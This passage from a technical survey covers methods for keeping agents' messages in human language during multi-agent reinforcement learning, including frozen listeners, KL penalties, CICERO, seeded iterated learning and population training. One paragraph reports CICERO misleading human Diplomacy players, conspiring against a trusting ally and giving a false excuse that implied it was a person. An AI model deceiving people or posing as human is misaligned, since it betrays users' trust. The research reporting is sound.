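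Averaging the guesses of many frozen listeners removes most of this advantage. If a single listener gives the target a probability of 0.98 after reading a nonsense string, the speaker's reward is close to the maximum. If thirty listeners split their guesses evenly among three pictures, their average probability for the target is about a third, and the string earns no more than a random one. "Red circle" still earns a high reward because all thirty agree that it describes the target.

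In the experiment, each listener in the group learned from different examples and reached at least 92 per cent accuracy. With 30 listeners, the speaker did nearly as well with new listeners as with those it trained against, and 48 per cent of its word pieces came from the shape vocabulary, though this share varied widely. Imitating a group by switching off random parts of a single listener, which takes less computing, did not help. Wang and colleagues' speaker began without English, so the test is harsher than most cases of drift. But it does show that a single frozen listener does little to constrain the speaker's language when nothing else constrains it.

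### Which tie to use

The methods protect against different failures, and most of them combine:

| Method | What the designer needs | What it limits | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model term | Text of the same kind as the messages | Loss of grammar | Fluent words for the wrong things |
| Image term | Pictures of what the messages describe, and a model that matches them with text | Wrong words for visible things | Anything the pictures don't show |
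| KL penalty | A frozen copy of the speaker, and trial runs to set β | Forgetting, and abrupt changes of vocabulary | Changes that earn a large enough reward |
| Reranking | A frozen model that often proposes a useful sentence | Loss of grammar and most changes of word meaning | Private readings of the chosen sentences |
| Fixed listener | A listener trained on human language | Codes that need a co-operating partner | Strings that exploit that listener's mistakes |

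Before choosing any of them, a designer should check how much the speaker has to learn. In the translation game, training only the listener achieved most of the gain without degrading the English. If the frozen speaker is good enough, the remaining points may not be worth the risk.

If the speaker has to adapt and its sentences already cover the task, noisy-channel reranking has worked best with people, at least in one small clip-art world. If the task calls for sentences that the pretrained model rarely writes, that model has to be trained on the reward. A sensible minimum is then a KL penalty that keeps the speaker close to its state before joint training, with a grounding term wherever human-labelled data exists for what the messages describe.

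None of these methods stops a speaker from giving a true English sentence a private meaning with a partner that learns. To prevent that, the reward would have to stop shaping the messages at all, and Meta's researchers came close to this in the board game Diplomacy.

### CICERO, an agent that plans in moves and talks in imitation

In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. They need allies but may betray them. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes CICERO, a program that played the game against people in English. Its builders included Mike Lewis, who had worked on the 2017 negotiators, and Athul Paul Jacob, who had studied drift in MiniRTS. The paper cites both earlier projects as cases where self-play gave high task success but uninterpretable language.

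CICERO separates deciding what to do from writing about it. Its 2.7-billion-parameter dialogue model learned only by imitating 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games between people. The researchers labelled each training message with an intent, meaning the moves that the sender and the recipient would most likely make if the conversation ended there. The model learned to write the kind of message a person sends with that intent. During play, a planning program supplies the intent and the dialogue model writes a message based on it.

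Reinforcement learning trained only CICERO's planning component, in self-play without conversation. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe CICERO as fine-tuning language models with multi-agent reinforcement learning, but Bakhtin and colleagues report no reward-based training of its language model.

The agent's moves also had to stay close to human play. The team had found that an agent trained purely by self-play could be superhuman in a two-player version of the game but still do badly among several people, because it didn't share their habits. An agent trained purely by imitation can follow human habits too closely. Meta's own account, *CICERO* (2022), gives the example of a player who thanks the agent for agreeing to leave Paris. In human games such messages follow real agreements, so an imitator might leave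 Paris even if it had never agreed to and the move was a blunder.

CICERO's planner, piKL, settles this with a KL penalty on moves. It gives each move a probability proportional to

τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is the probability that a person would make move a, Q(a) is its expected value and λ is the strength of the tie. This is the formula from the "punk" example with moves in place of words. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* develops the method for the game without talk and tests it in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people.

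Finally, CICERO filters its messages. In a small test, a group of 16 classifiers caught 83 per cent of nonsensical messages. Another filter, which removes messages that don't fit the intent, caught 65 per cent of them in a test set and discarded 24 per cent of all messages. Bakhtin and colleagues also asked experts to judge unfiltered messages in 126 game situations. When the model was given intents, 93 per cent of its messages fitted the agent's plan, compared with 76 per cent for a language model given neither the intent nor the state of the board.

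CICERO played 40 online games against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, more than twice the other players' average, and it finished in the top tenth of those who played more than once. Its messages stayed readable enough that no player wrote during a game that they thought it was a machine, although one voiced a suspicion afterwards. The filters missed some mistakes, and CICERO sometimes contradicted its own plans.

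CICERO's messages were readable but not always trustworthy. Bakhtin and colleagues tried to make it honest by basing each message on the moves it currently intended to make. But the planner recomputes the intent after every message CICERO sends or receives, and CICERO plays the latest one, so a sincere promise can become false within minutes. Another filter holds back messages that would weaken its position. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) collects cases in which CICERO misled people, such as conspiring with Germany to trick England while England trusted it. After a ten-minute outage, it gave a player a false excuse that implied it was a person with a girlfriend. Such excuses can be expected from a model that imitates human players.

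CICERO's dialogue also seems to have contributed less to its success than its choice of moves. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports two dozen further games with people, totalling more than 200 hours of human play. CICERO consistently outplayed them, but it was weak at persuasion and deception. Keeping the dialogue model out of reinforcement learning protects its English but also leaves it with no training in persuading people.

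### Learning a small human language with the task

CICERO needed a large pretrained model and millions of human messages. Toquebiau and colleagues kept messages readable with much less by teaching agents a tiny, human-defined language. In one of their tasks, four agents hunt two prey on a grid, each seeing only the squares nearby. A hand-written program, called an oracle, turns what an agent sees into a description such as "Prey North".

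The agents learn to hunt by reinforcement learning while learning to describe what they see by copying the oracle's descriptions. Another training term teaches them to match descriptions with observations, so that they can read one another's messages. This keeps their messages close to human language throughout training. Other researchers have applied the same idea to human-written data.

Across five tasks, these agents ended up outperforming agents that could not send messages and three kinds of agents that developed their own signals. Their messages averaged 1.19 symbols. Agents that learned the language but could not send messages also outperformed silent agents that had never learned it, so the descriptions helped agents interpret what they saw as well as communicate. When Toquebiau and colleagues mixed agents from different training runs, success fell only moderately.

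The researchers inserted messages by hand to see whether the words kept their meaning. An agent told that prey was to the north became more likely to go north. The effect of "west" was less clear, because these agents already tended to go left when they received no message. This directly tests how the listener responds to a word, but not whether people understand what the speakers send. Relying on an oracle also requires someone to write rules for everything worth mentioning. If the oracle has no word for a wounded prey, the agents can't report one in the human language.

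Newer systems use large language models to supply the wording. Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Encoders Enable Robust Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained an encoder on messages between language-model agents and gave it to smaller agents, which could then interpret phrasings they had not seen. *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026) reports that grounding in language raised the share of subgoals chosen correctly from about 60 to nearly 90 per cent. Its agents also adapted to about 70 per cent of people's spoken-style updates, against 50 per cent without grounding. Both results concern how well agents understand language given to them, and don't show whether people can understand the messages the agents produce.

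In *LangMARL* (2026), each agent is a language model whose strategy is a written set of instructions. Learning revises these instructions instead of numeric weights, as in other systems, so people can at least inspect what changes. The instructions could still introduce a new use of a word.

*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) lists as an advantage of such systems that a human supervisor can read the agents' messages without decoding them. One of its examples, FAMA, keeps fine-tuning the language model on the task while the agents talk in English. Lee and colleagues' translators lost half their English score in this situation, so a supervisor can rely on the wording only after testing whether its meaning has changed.

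## Mixing human data into training and learning in generations

A speaker can also continue training on human examples while it learns from the game reward, as Facebook's negotiation agents did in 2017. In the clip-art game, a small amount of caption training made a reward-trained speaker easier for people to understand, though still harder to understand than a captioner that had never played the game. How much this helps depends on when the human examples are used, how heavily they are weighted, and what they are about.

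### Human examples alongside self-play

Lowe and colleagues named this family of methods supervised self-play. The methods need a game with a reward and examples of experts playing it in the target language. Lowe and colleagues treat the reward and the examples as constraints on the language, which must agree with the examples and earn a high reward. Far fewer languages satisfy both constraints than satisfy either one.

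They compared six schedules:

| Schedule | What happens |
|---|---|
| Self-play first | The agents invent a code, then imitate the examples |
| Imitation first | The agents imitate the examples, then train only by self-play |
| Random mix | Each update is imitation with a fixed probability, otherwise self-play |
| Alternation | After initial imitation, a block of self-play updates, a block of imitation updates, and so on |
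| Alternation with a frozen speaker | The same, but the speaker stops changing after the initial imitation |
| Alternation with random freezing | The same, but chance decides each time whether the speaker may change |

One test was the image game with nine distractors. In the other, a speaker described objects with six properties, each with ten possible values, in a small artificial language with one word for each value. In both tests, the score was how well the trained listener did on new inputs when paired with an expert speaker of the target language. The results therefore measure how well an agent understands a language, and are only indirect evidence about whether a speaker drifts.

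In both games, agents did best when they used all the human examples for imitation before any self-play. Lowe and colleagues argue that inventing a code is hard because the listener gains nothing by attending to uninformative messages, and the speaker gains nothing by making messages informative while the listener ignores them, so the pair can stay stuck indefinitely. They add that the codes that do emerge are unlike human language and so give the listener little help in learning it. In the object game, self-play improved on plain imitation only when the agents had first trained on at least 17 human examples.

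The last reason is that imitation after self-play repairs an invented code badly. Lowe and colleagues showed this in a setup with ten words for the ten values of one property. Suppose self-play has settled on "word 1 means blue" and "word 5 means red", and the human examples then teach that word 1 means red. Imitation corrects word 1 but doesn't change word 5, so two words now mean red and none means blue. Agents that imitated first avoided this problem. They learned the words covered by the examples, and self-play then gave the remaining words distinct values.

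Even if each word gets a distinct value, it may not be the right one. If the examples cover four of the ten words, the other six can be matched to the remaining six values in 720 ways, all of which earn the full reward. Self-play can determine a missing word's value by elimination only if no other word is missing. Otherwise, a designer who needs a particular word to keep its human meaning has to make sure the examples contain it.

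In the image game, imitation followed only by self-play did much worse than the schedules that kept returning to the captions. When training alternated between the two, the listener's score on human language usually fell after each block of self-play, then recovered to a higher level than before in the next block of imitation. Freezing the speaker helped slightly. The differences between the remaining schedules were small, and Lowe and colleagues doubt that the same ranking would hold in another domain.

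### Languages that pass through learners

Another approach borrows from the linguist Simon Kirby's proposal that human languages got their structure by adapting to being learned. Nobody hears every sentence of a language, so each child has to generalise from a sample, and patterns that help a learner generalise survive better than arbitrary ones. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026) describes the basic model, called iterated learning. A pupil with no language learns from a random subset of a tutor's pairs of meanings and signals, then becomes the next pupil's tutor. The limited sample is called the learning bottleneck.

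Five properties with five possible values each make 3,125 possible objects. If a language has an unrelated name for every object, a pupil who sees ten objects learns only ten of the 3,125 names, so most of the language would be lost after one generation. A language with one word per value has only 25 words. Ten random objects include any given value with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent, so the pupil can fully describe about 57 per cent of all objects on average.

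Repeated learning also amplifies whatever learners find easy. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation with 300 generations of ten small neural networks learning quantifiers, which are words like "some" and "most". The quantifiers started with random meanings, which became almost entirely monotone across many bottleneck sizes. A monotone quantifier such as "at least three" stays true if more things fit the description, whereas "an even number of" can become false.

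For someone trying to preserve English, this is a warning. Griffiths and Kalish proved that a chain of ideal learners ends up with the languages its learners favoured before they saw any data, as Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) recount in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. A simple case shows how. Suppose that in each generation there is a probability u that the sample fails to distinguish English from a rival code, and the pupil then falls back on its prior preference, choosing English with probability q. Otherwise it copies its tutor. If the chain begins with English, the probability that generation n speaks it is

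Pₙ = q + (1 − q)(1 − u)ⁿ

With u = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the share of the language that is still English is 48 per cent after ten generations and 23 per cent after thirty. A tighter bottleneck increases u, so English is lost faster. If the pupils strongly favour English, with q = 0.99, the share never falls below 99 per cent. Iterated learning can therefore preserve a human language if the pupils start with a strong bias towards it.

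Learning alone isn't sufficient either. The easiest language to learn has one word for everything, and Kirby and colleagues found in experiments that chains of learners drift towards such degenerate languages unless they also have to communicate.

### Copy, train, imitate

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* turns this into a training method. The "seed" is a speaker pretrained on human language. The method keeps two versions of each agent, a student that persists throughout training and a teacher that lasts for one generation.

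1. Copy the student speaker and student listener. The copies are the teachers.
2. Train the teachers jointly on the task for k1 steps.
3. Have the teacher speaker write a message for each of many unlabelled situations, always choosing its most probable next word.
4. Train the student speaker to imitate these messages for k2 steps.
5. Hold the student speaker fixed and train the student listener on the task, usually for about as many steps, so that it can follow the new messages.
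6. Discard the teachers and start again from step 1.

The student speaker learns only from its teacher's examples, never directly from the reward. After pretraining, the method uses no human data. In the translation game, it needs only French sentences and their German translations.

Kirby's bottleneck limits the number of examples a student sees. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) points out that most neural versions instead limit what the student can extract from its examples. Here the short imitation phase sets that limit. A student trained for a few hundred steps will pick up changes that appear consistently across many messages before it memorises the teacher's oddities.

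Labelling with the teacher's most probable word probably matters too. If a teacher writes "punk" for "child" 37 per cent of the time and "child" the other 63 per cent, every label will be "child" and the error won't appear in the student's training data. If the teacher writes "punk" 60 per cent of the time, every label will be "punk". This kind of labelling removes a new usage while it is less common than the old one and entrenches it once it is more common, so the length of the teacher's training is important.

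Two other designs failed for reasons that fit the theory. Starting each student from random weights, as studies of invented codes do, would lose the preference for English. Resetting each student to the original pretrained model would keep that preference, but when the researchers tried this, the task score soon stopped improving because each new student lost the previous students' progress.

### A game with ten labelled objects

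The researchers first tried the method on the 3,125 objects described above. The correct language had one word for each of the 25 values. They gave the agents correct descriptions of only ten objects, because with any more the agents learned the whole language and there was no drift to study. The agents then trained on 30 other objects without descriptions, and the researchers tested them on the remaining 3,100 or so. The task score was the share of properties the listener got right, and the language score was the share of words the speaker got right. Both began near 65 per cent.

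All the methods mastered the 30 training objects, so they differed only on new ones. Plain joint training and supervised self-play improved both scores, but the task score ended above the language score, which means the listeners were recovering some properties from wrong words. In one case the speaker gradually replaced the correct word for a value with the word next to it in the vocabulary. The language score under supervised self-play also became unstable late in training, perhaps because the agents had overfitted the ten examples. Seeded iterated learning did clearly better than either method on both scores.

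Varying the length of the phases changed the outcome:

| Setting | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| k1 too small | Both scores poor | Imitation keeps interrupting the teacher before it has learned much |
| k1 too large | Both scores poor | The teacher has already drifted, and the student copies the drift |
| k2 too small | Both scores poor | The student doesn't absorb what the teacher learned |
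| k2 very large | Little harm if the student copies the most probable words, a falling language score if it copies all the teacher's word probabilities | Full probabilities include the teacher's rare usages, and a long phase gives the student time to learn them |

The last row surprised the researchers, who had expected a long imitation phase to do harm in both cases. It suggests that the labels were part of the bottleneck. The toy language is also a favourable case, because it has the regular structure that iterated learning rewards. English has irregular verbs, idioms and words with several meanings, which a learner could easily lose.

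### French, English and German again

The natural-language test used Lee and colleagues' French–English–German translation game. Teachers trained for 4,000 steps, and student speakers imitated them for only 200. The last two columns below show the negative log probability a language model assigned to the English (lower is better) and how often an image model could use the English to pick the right photograph out of 20. Scores are averages over five runs.

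| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Negative log probability | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Listener only | 22.02 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Joint, task alone | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Joint, with capped message length | 26.94 | 23.41 | 5.04 | 18.9% |
| Supervised self-play, weight 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, weight 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
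| Supervised self-play, weight 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

According to the paper's text, plain joint training gained 11.32 BLEU in German and lost 10.2 in English. The table, which records each run at its best German score, shows a larger English loss of almost 15 points. The seeded method gained 12.6 in German and kept its English score.

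These numbers should not be compared with those of Lee and colleagues, whose pretrained speaker began at 27.18 in English, not 29.39, and was trained by REINFORCE instead of the straight-through Gumbel method. With messages capped in length, joint training on the task alone lowered the English score to 12.38 in their experiment and to 23.41 in this one. A method from one paper that looks better than a method from the other may only have started from a better speaker or used a different estimator.

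Supervised self-play here means adding the two losses at every step:

L = L_task + α L_human

where L_human is the imitation loss on the pretraining data and α is the weight in the table. As long as training leaves L no higher than it was at the start,

rise in L_human ≤ (fall in L_task) / α

With α at 0.1, a one-unit gain on the task offsets a ten-unit increase in the speaker's imitation loss, but with α at 5 it offsets an increase of only a fifth of a unit. This is why a low weight gave a good German score and poor English, and a high weight gave the best English and the weakest German of the three.

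However, the human data limit drift only on the kind of sentence they contain. The imitation data were transcripts of TED talks, while the agents played with photo captions, so a speaker can keep translating talks well while its translations of captions drift.

The seeded method has a small advantage over a weight of 1. It scored 0.9 points higher in German, 0.3 points lower in English and 2 percentage points lower on finding the photograph. Its main benefit is that it needs no human data during training and no search for the right weight, although it has phase lengths to set.

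The seeded speaker's English was more probable than the pretrained speaker's, but it described the pictures no better. The pretrained speaker's English was not good to begin with, and the seeded speaker preserved that level. For a picture of a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the pretrained speaker wrote "a man named after a rock man" and the seeded speaker wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad".

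The researchers also asked 22 people to compare translations in pairs. When people could see the French, they preferred the seeded speaker to the pretrained one 60 per cent of the time and to supervised self-play 63 per cent. Neither result was statistically significant, since each pair of methods got only about 32 comparisons on average. People strongly preferred all three methods to plain joint training. When they saw only the English, they leaned towards the pretrained speaker. The human caption was the overall favourite, winning 77 per cent of its comparisons with the seeded speaker when the French was visible and 98 per cent when it wasn't.

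Another test also suggests that the imitation phase is what protects against drift. In most generations, the student's English was more probable under a language model than its teacher's. When the researchers stopped the generations after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score immediately began to fall steeply while the German score kept rising. Learning in generations had held drift back without removing its cause, so a developer who uses it has to continue it for as long as joint training lasts.

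### Putting the two together

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) ran both methods for longer in their follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, and found a weakness in each.

In supervised self-play, the English score dropped suddenly after about 150,000 steps, and this collapse was reproducible. A larger weight on the supervised loss delayed it but lowered the task score. To look for the cause, Lu and colleagues compared the directions in which the two losses pushed the speaker's parameters. They measured the cosine of the angle between these directions, which is 1 if they agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine stayed around zero early on and turned negative just as the English score collapsed. The losses had begun to conflict, perhaps because the talks and the captions use different words. The timing suggests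 that this conflict contributed to the collapse, but Lu and colleagues say that the exact mechanism is unclear.

The seeded method did not collapse, but it predicted human sentences worse. The language-model score in the table measures whether the speaker's messages look like English. Lu and colleagues also measured the probability the speaker assigns to a human translation. A speaker that always produces the same few safe phrases does well on the first measure and badly on the second. The seeded speaker fits that pattern, as one might expect from a student trained only on its teacher's most probable words. Such an agent could have trouble with what people write even if its own messages are easy to read.

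The combined method changes only the teacher's training, adding the imitation loss on human data to the task loss:

| Method | Teacher learns from | Student speaker learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised self-play | No teacher | Task reward and human data |
| Seeded iterated learning | Task reward | Teacher's messages |
| Supervised seeded iterated learning | Task reward and human data | Teacher's messages |

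The combination had the highest English score at the end of training, a German score similar to those of the two methods it combines, and no collapse. It predicted human sentences better than the seeded method but not as well as supervised self-play. The two losses also did not conflict in its teachers, possibly because the method replaces each teacher after only about 3,000 training steps.

Lu and colleagues tried mixing human sentences into the student's examples, a seemingly simpler way to do the same thing, and found it unstable and very sensitive to the proportions. Even its best setting did worse than the combined method. They suggest that a student learning from two different kinds of English has trouble finding the regularities in either.

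For 200,000 steps, plain joint training took 17 hours and the seeded method 18, while supervised self-play and the combination took 24 each, so reusing human data added the most time. If a developer has human data that closely match the task, supervised self-play is the simplest option, but it needs monitoring for a late collapse. Without such data, the seeded method adds very little training time. The combination is the safer choice for long runs, though the evidence comes from a single translation game with small recurrent networks.

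### What carries over to large language models

Developers of large language models also combine imitation with reinforcement learning, usually imitating first and applying reinforcement learning afterwards, as *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Several methods from 2025 mix the two instead, much like the schedules of Lowe and colleagues. *SRFT* (2025) applies both losses in one stage and changes their weights during training. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) adjusts the mixture according to how often the model's own attempts succeed. *SuperRL* (2025) switches between the two example by example, falling back on imitation where reward is scarce.

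Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, argue that much of the reported gain from mixing came from faulty comparisons. A software bug had discarded part of the training signal in the imitation-only baselines. After this bug and a smaller one were fixed, imitation followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 per cent on mathematics benchmarks with one 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 53.2 per cent for the best mixed method. With a general-purpose model of similar size, the averages were 43.7 and 21.5 per cent.

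This seems to contradict the image game, where returning to the human captions helped. But Limozin and colleagues studied a model working alone, with no listener adapting alongside it, and they measured correct answers, not drift. A schedule that is best for solving problems could still be worse for keeping the text readable. Limozin and colleagues also took their examples from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning and whose developers had struggled with readability. A student that imitates DeepSeek-R1 is tied to its English, which may already have drifted from people's.

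Sullivan and Koller (2026) give some theoretical support for keeping imitation in the mixture. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, they prove that imitation training on a fixed dataset keeps a model within a finite distance of human language, while rewarding only correct final answers sets no limit on that distance. The finite distance may still be large, and it depends on how close the dataset is to human language.

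Developers use similar teacher-and-student loops to make models more capable. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) observes that developers often use a model trained by reinforcement learning to write examples for weaker models or to start the next round of training, without releasing it. *Allspark* (2026) names Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 as models whose developers trained specialist teachers and then merged their abilities into one student. In the merging method, on-policy distillation, the student typically writes the text and the teacher supplies its word probabilities. In the toy game, drift passed to the student in the variant where it copied the teacher's full probabilities for a long time, but whether this happens in models as large as these is unknown. No published experiment seems to have tested seeded iterated learning as a protection against drift in language-model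 agents that train together.

The closest evidence about repeated generations comes from Guo and colleagues, whose models trained on their own text without any game. They had two 7-billion-parameter models write 50,000 passages, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the result to write the next 50,000, repeating this for ten generations. They then measured whether sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical structure. In English this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The score did not decline in this way when another model kept only the 70 per cent of passages that did best on tests such as question answering and summarising, but it did when the 70 per cent were selected at random.

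That matches the older finding that chains of learners need communication as well as a bottleneck. The result calls for caution because it comes from a single preprint with five runs per condition, and all of its predictions came true. If it holds, repeated copying from teacher to student needs some check that the messages still work for a reader. In the seeded method, the game provides that check, but the reader is the trained listener.

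Teachers can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the reward. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), language-model agents learned by reinforcement in social games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the runs that did badly, the word probabilities recorded when the model wrote its messages came to differ from those used in training. The resulting faulty updates damaged the agents' language, and the agents stopped following the required message format. A student trained on such a teacher's messages would learn the same faults, so each teacher's messages need checking before a student trains on them.

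## Training with many partners and many tasks

Human data and frozen models keep a speaker using English from outside the game. The game itself might help if the speaker had to communicate with several listeners or use the same words for several goals. A private meaning that one partner has learned is useless with a partner that hasn't, and a misreading that raises the score in one task may lower it in another.

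In the two-button game, training moves a speaker towards or away from English depending on how its listener reads the phrases. With several listeners, the direction depends on the average probability that they follow the English meaning. Suppose three listeners have probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. A speaker that plays only with the first moves towards the reversed code. A speaker that plays with all three moves towards English, because the average is 0.6. Once it sends the correct phrase more than half the time, training moves the first listener back towards English too. If the average were 0.4, the speaker would move away from English, no matter how reliably one of the listeners followed the English meaning.

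### Three partners instead of one

Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, tried training with many partners on the kind of photograph game Chattopadhyay and colleagues had tested with people. A second agent takes the person's place, asking ten questions about each photograph and updating its estimate of the photograph after each answer. Both agents earn a reward when the estimate improves.

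The agents first imitated human dialogues and then trained on the reward. A single pair soon lost its English. One question read "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?" The researchers then trained one questioner with three answerers, and three questioners with one answerer, choosing the pair at random for each batch of photographs. They asked 61 people to rank the dialogues of all four systems on 102 photographs:

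| Average rank (1 is best, 4 is worst) | Imitation only | One pair | One questioner, three answerers | Three questioners, one answerer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of questions | 1.97 | 3.57 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| Grammar of questions | 2.16 | 3.67 | 2.24 | 1.91 |
| Relevance of answers | 2.09 | 3.77 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
| Grammar of answers | 2.20 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 1.98 |

The single pair did worst on every measure, and the other three performed about equally for the most part. The researchers report that the groups found the right photograph about as well as the single pair did.

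The three agents in a shared role split the batches between them, so they may have drifted less simply because each trained a third as much. That can't explain the result for the lone questioner, which trained on every batch, as the questioner in the single pair had. The rank for relevance still improved from 3.57 to 2.20. However, the lone questioner's partners changed three times more slowly, which may help in itself.

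A second limitation is that the researchers measured the agents as soon as the human data had been phased out. At the start of reward training, human dialogue covered nine of the ten rounds for each photograph, and this share fell to zero over ten passes through the data. The results therefore don't show whether a group keeps its English once the human data is gone. The judges also read the dialogues without having to act on them, so they might have missed a private meaning in a fluent answer.

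### Why larger groups often make no difference

People in larger groups develop simpler and more consistent languages. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment that found this effect by dividing 150 people into groups of different sizes. Neural agents mostly fail to reproduce the effect.

In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) trained equal numbers of speakers and listeners to invent a code for photographs. The listeners had to pick the target from up to 1,024 candidates. At every step, the researchers paired the agents at random, with as many pairs as speakers, so that each agent trained as often on average as in a single pair. Over ten runs per setting, they found "little to no systematic benefit" from a larger group. Rita and colleagues got the same result with four-attribute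 objects. As the groups grew from 2 speakers and 2 listeners to 20 of each, all four of their measures of language quality correlated slightly or moderately negatively with group size.

Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, explain why. If every listener hears every speaker, the best any listener can do is to work backwards from the speakers' combined habits:

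p(x | m) = p(x) Σᵢ πᵢ(m | x) / Σ p(x′) Σᵢ πᵢ(m | x′)

where πᵢ(m | x) is the probability that speaker i sends message m for object x, and the outer sum in the denominator runs over all objects x′. All the listeners end up with this same rule. Together, the speakers then earn what one speaker would earn by picking one of their habits at random each time, and the formula for that reward has the same form whether there are two speakers or two hundred.

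Training with many partners does not require the speakers to agree. If one speaker writes "child" for a child and another writes "punk", a listener that hears both can learn both words, and every pair succeeds. The reward falls only if two speakers use the same message for different things. Agents with 20 symbols and ten positions have about ten trillion possible messages, so they can easily avoid this.

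Conflicting meanings are harder to avoid when agents have few signals. Kondylidis and colleagues repeated their game of lights and switches with three agents from the start. A listener that hears the same signal from two partners can't succeed with both if they mean opposite things by it, unless it keeps track of who is speaking. The researchers measured successful misunderstandings, in which a round succeeds although the speaker would have read its own signal differently. This measure fell from 0.44 after 100 rounds to 0.06 after 5,000.

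English probably lies between these cases. A group should resist a speaker that swaps "red" and "blue", because the swap conflicts with every other speaker that uses those words properly. Calling children "punks" causes almost no conflict, because the other speakers rarely need that word. If so, training with several partners prevents swaps of common words better than it prevents odd new synonyms. None of these experiments tested that.

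### Separating the listeners and slowing them down

To keep listeners from learning every speaker's dialect, Michel and colleagues combine each listener with one speaker into a single agent. The listener learns only from its own speaker's messages, but the speaker is still rewarded when other agents' listeners understand it. Because those listeners no longer adapt to other agents' speakers, the speakers have to make their languages more alike.

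They tested this with 20 agents arranged in a circle, each of which trained with its two neighbours, and then paired agents that had never met:

| Game | Training | Success with training partners | Success with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Standard | 97.1% | 5.4% |
| Photographs | Separated listeners | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Objects with four attributes | Standard | 99.9% | 7.8% |
| Objects with four attributes | Separated listeners | 99.8% | 40.4% |

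The change increased training time by only about 5 per cent. It worked far better for photographs than for the artificial objects, where success between pairs had a standard deviation of 29 points.

Rita and colleagues instead varied learning speed by changing how often each agent's weights were updated after a game. When speakers learned faster than listeners, the codes became more consistent and more compositional, and the speakers agreed more closely. The reverse happened when listeners learned faster. A fast listener learns whatever the speaker sends, so the speaker earns full reward as soon as each object has its own message, however arbitrary. With a slow listener, the speaker has to find messages that the listener already understands or can easily learn.

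The two-button equations suggest that slow listeners would also help to preserve English. If the listener learns at r times the speaker's speed, working through the equations shows that the pair keeps English when

(θ_E − ½) + √r (θ_I − ½) > 0

When r is 1, this is the earlier rule, and a speaker starting at 0.3 and a listener starting at 0.6 end up with the reversed code. If the listener learns at a ninth of the speaker's speed, the left side becomes 0.1 − 0.2/3, which is positive, so the same pair keeps English. When r is 0, the listener is frozen and its starting value alone determines the outcome. Slowing the listener therefore has a weaker version of the effect of freezing it, but a slow listener can still learn something new.

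When Rita and colleagues gave each agent in a group its own randomly drawn learning speed, group size began to matter. As groups grew from 2 to 20 agents on each side, compositionality rose by 22 per cent on average, the speakers came to agree almost perfectly, and results varied less from run to run. Even so, the best group did no better than two speakers and two listeners with well-chosen speeds. Tuning the agents' relative speeds may take less computation than training a large group.

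Chaabouni and colleagues found two other uses for a group. At intervals, they had several speakers imitate the one that had recently been most successful, and at test time they let the listeners vote. Both methods produced codes that worked better on noisy or new pictures. Imitating the most successful speaker could be risky for agents that start with English, because the speaker that scores best may have drifted.

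All these agents invented their own codes, so a group could at most develop a common language. There was no reason to expect people to understand it, as with the sketches in Kim's drawing game.

### Combining agents that trained apart

Lowe and colleagues instead trained 50 pairs of agents separately in their image game with English captions, using captions and self-play and varying only the random seed. How well agents from different pairs understood one another varied, and agents did slightly better with their own partners. The researchers then trained one student to imitate all 50 pairs, so that habits peculiar to one pair would have little influence. The student understood English captions better than an agent trained with ordinary supervised self-play. A majority vote among all 50 did better still, but requires running 50 networks for every message.

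This works like the vote among listeners in the opening example, except that separate runs can't influence one another. If each run of the two-button game has a 40 per cent chance of reversal, as for the listener at 0.6, there is about a 90 per cent chance that most of 50 runs would keep English. But a misreading that the game rewards in every run would win the vote.

The amount of human data still mattered a great deal. Lowe and colleagues compared students of two populations. Each agent had started with 1,000 human examples in the first population and 10,000 in the second. Both students did well with unfamiliar members of their own population, but the second student did much better with an expert in the target language. In the object game, they also trained a student on 50 invented languages with exactly the same regular structure as the target language. To reach 95 per cent accuracy, this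 student needed three times as many examples of the target language as a student whose 50 teachers had started from such examples. Many varied partners could teach the student what sort of language to expect, but not what each word meant.

### One listener, two opposite goals

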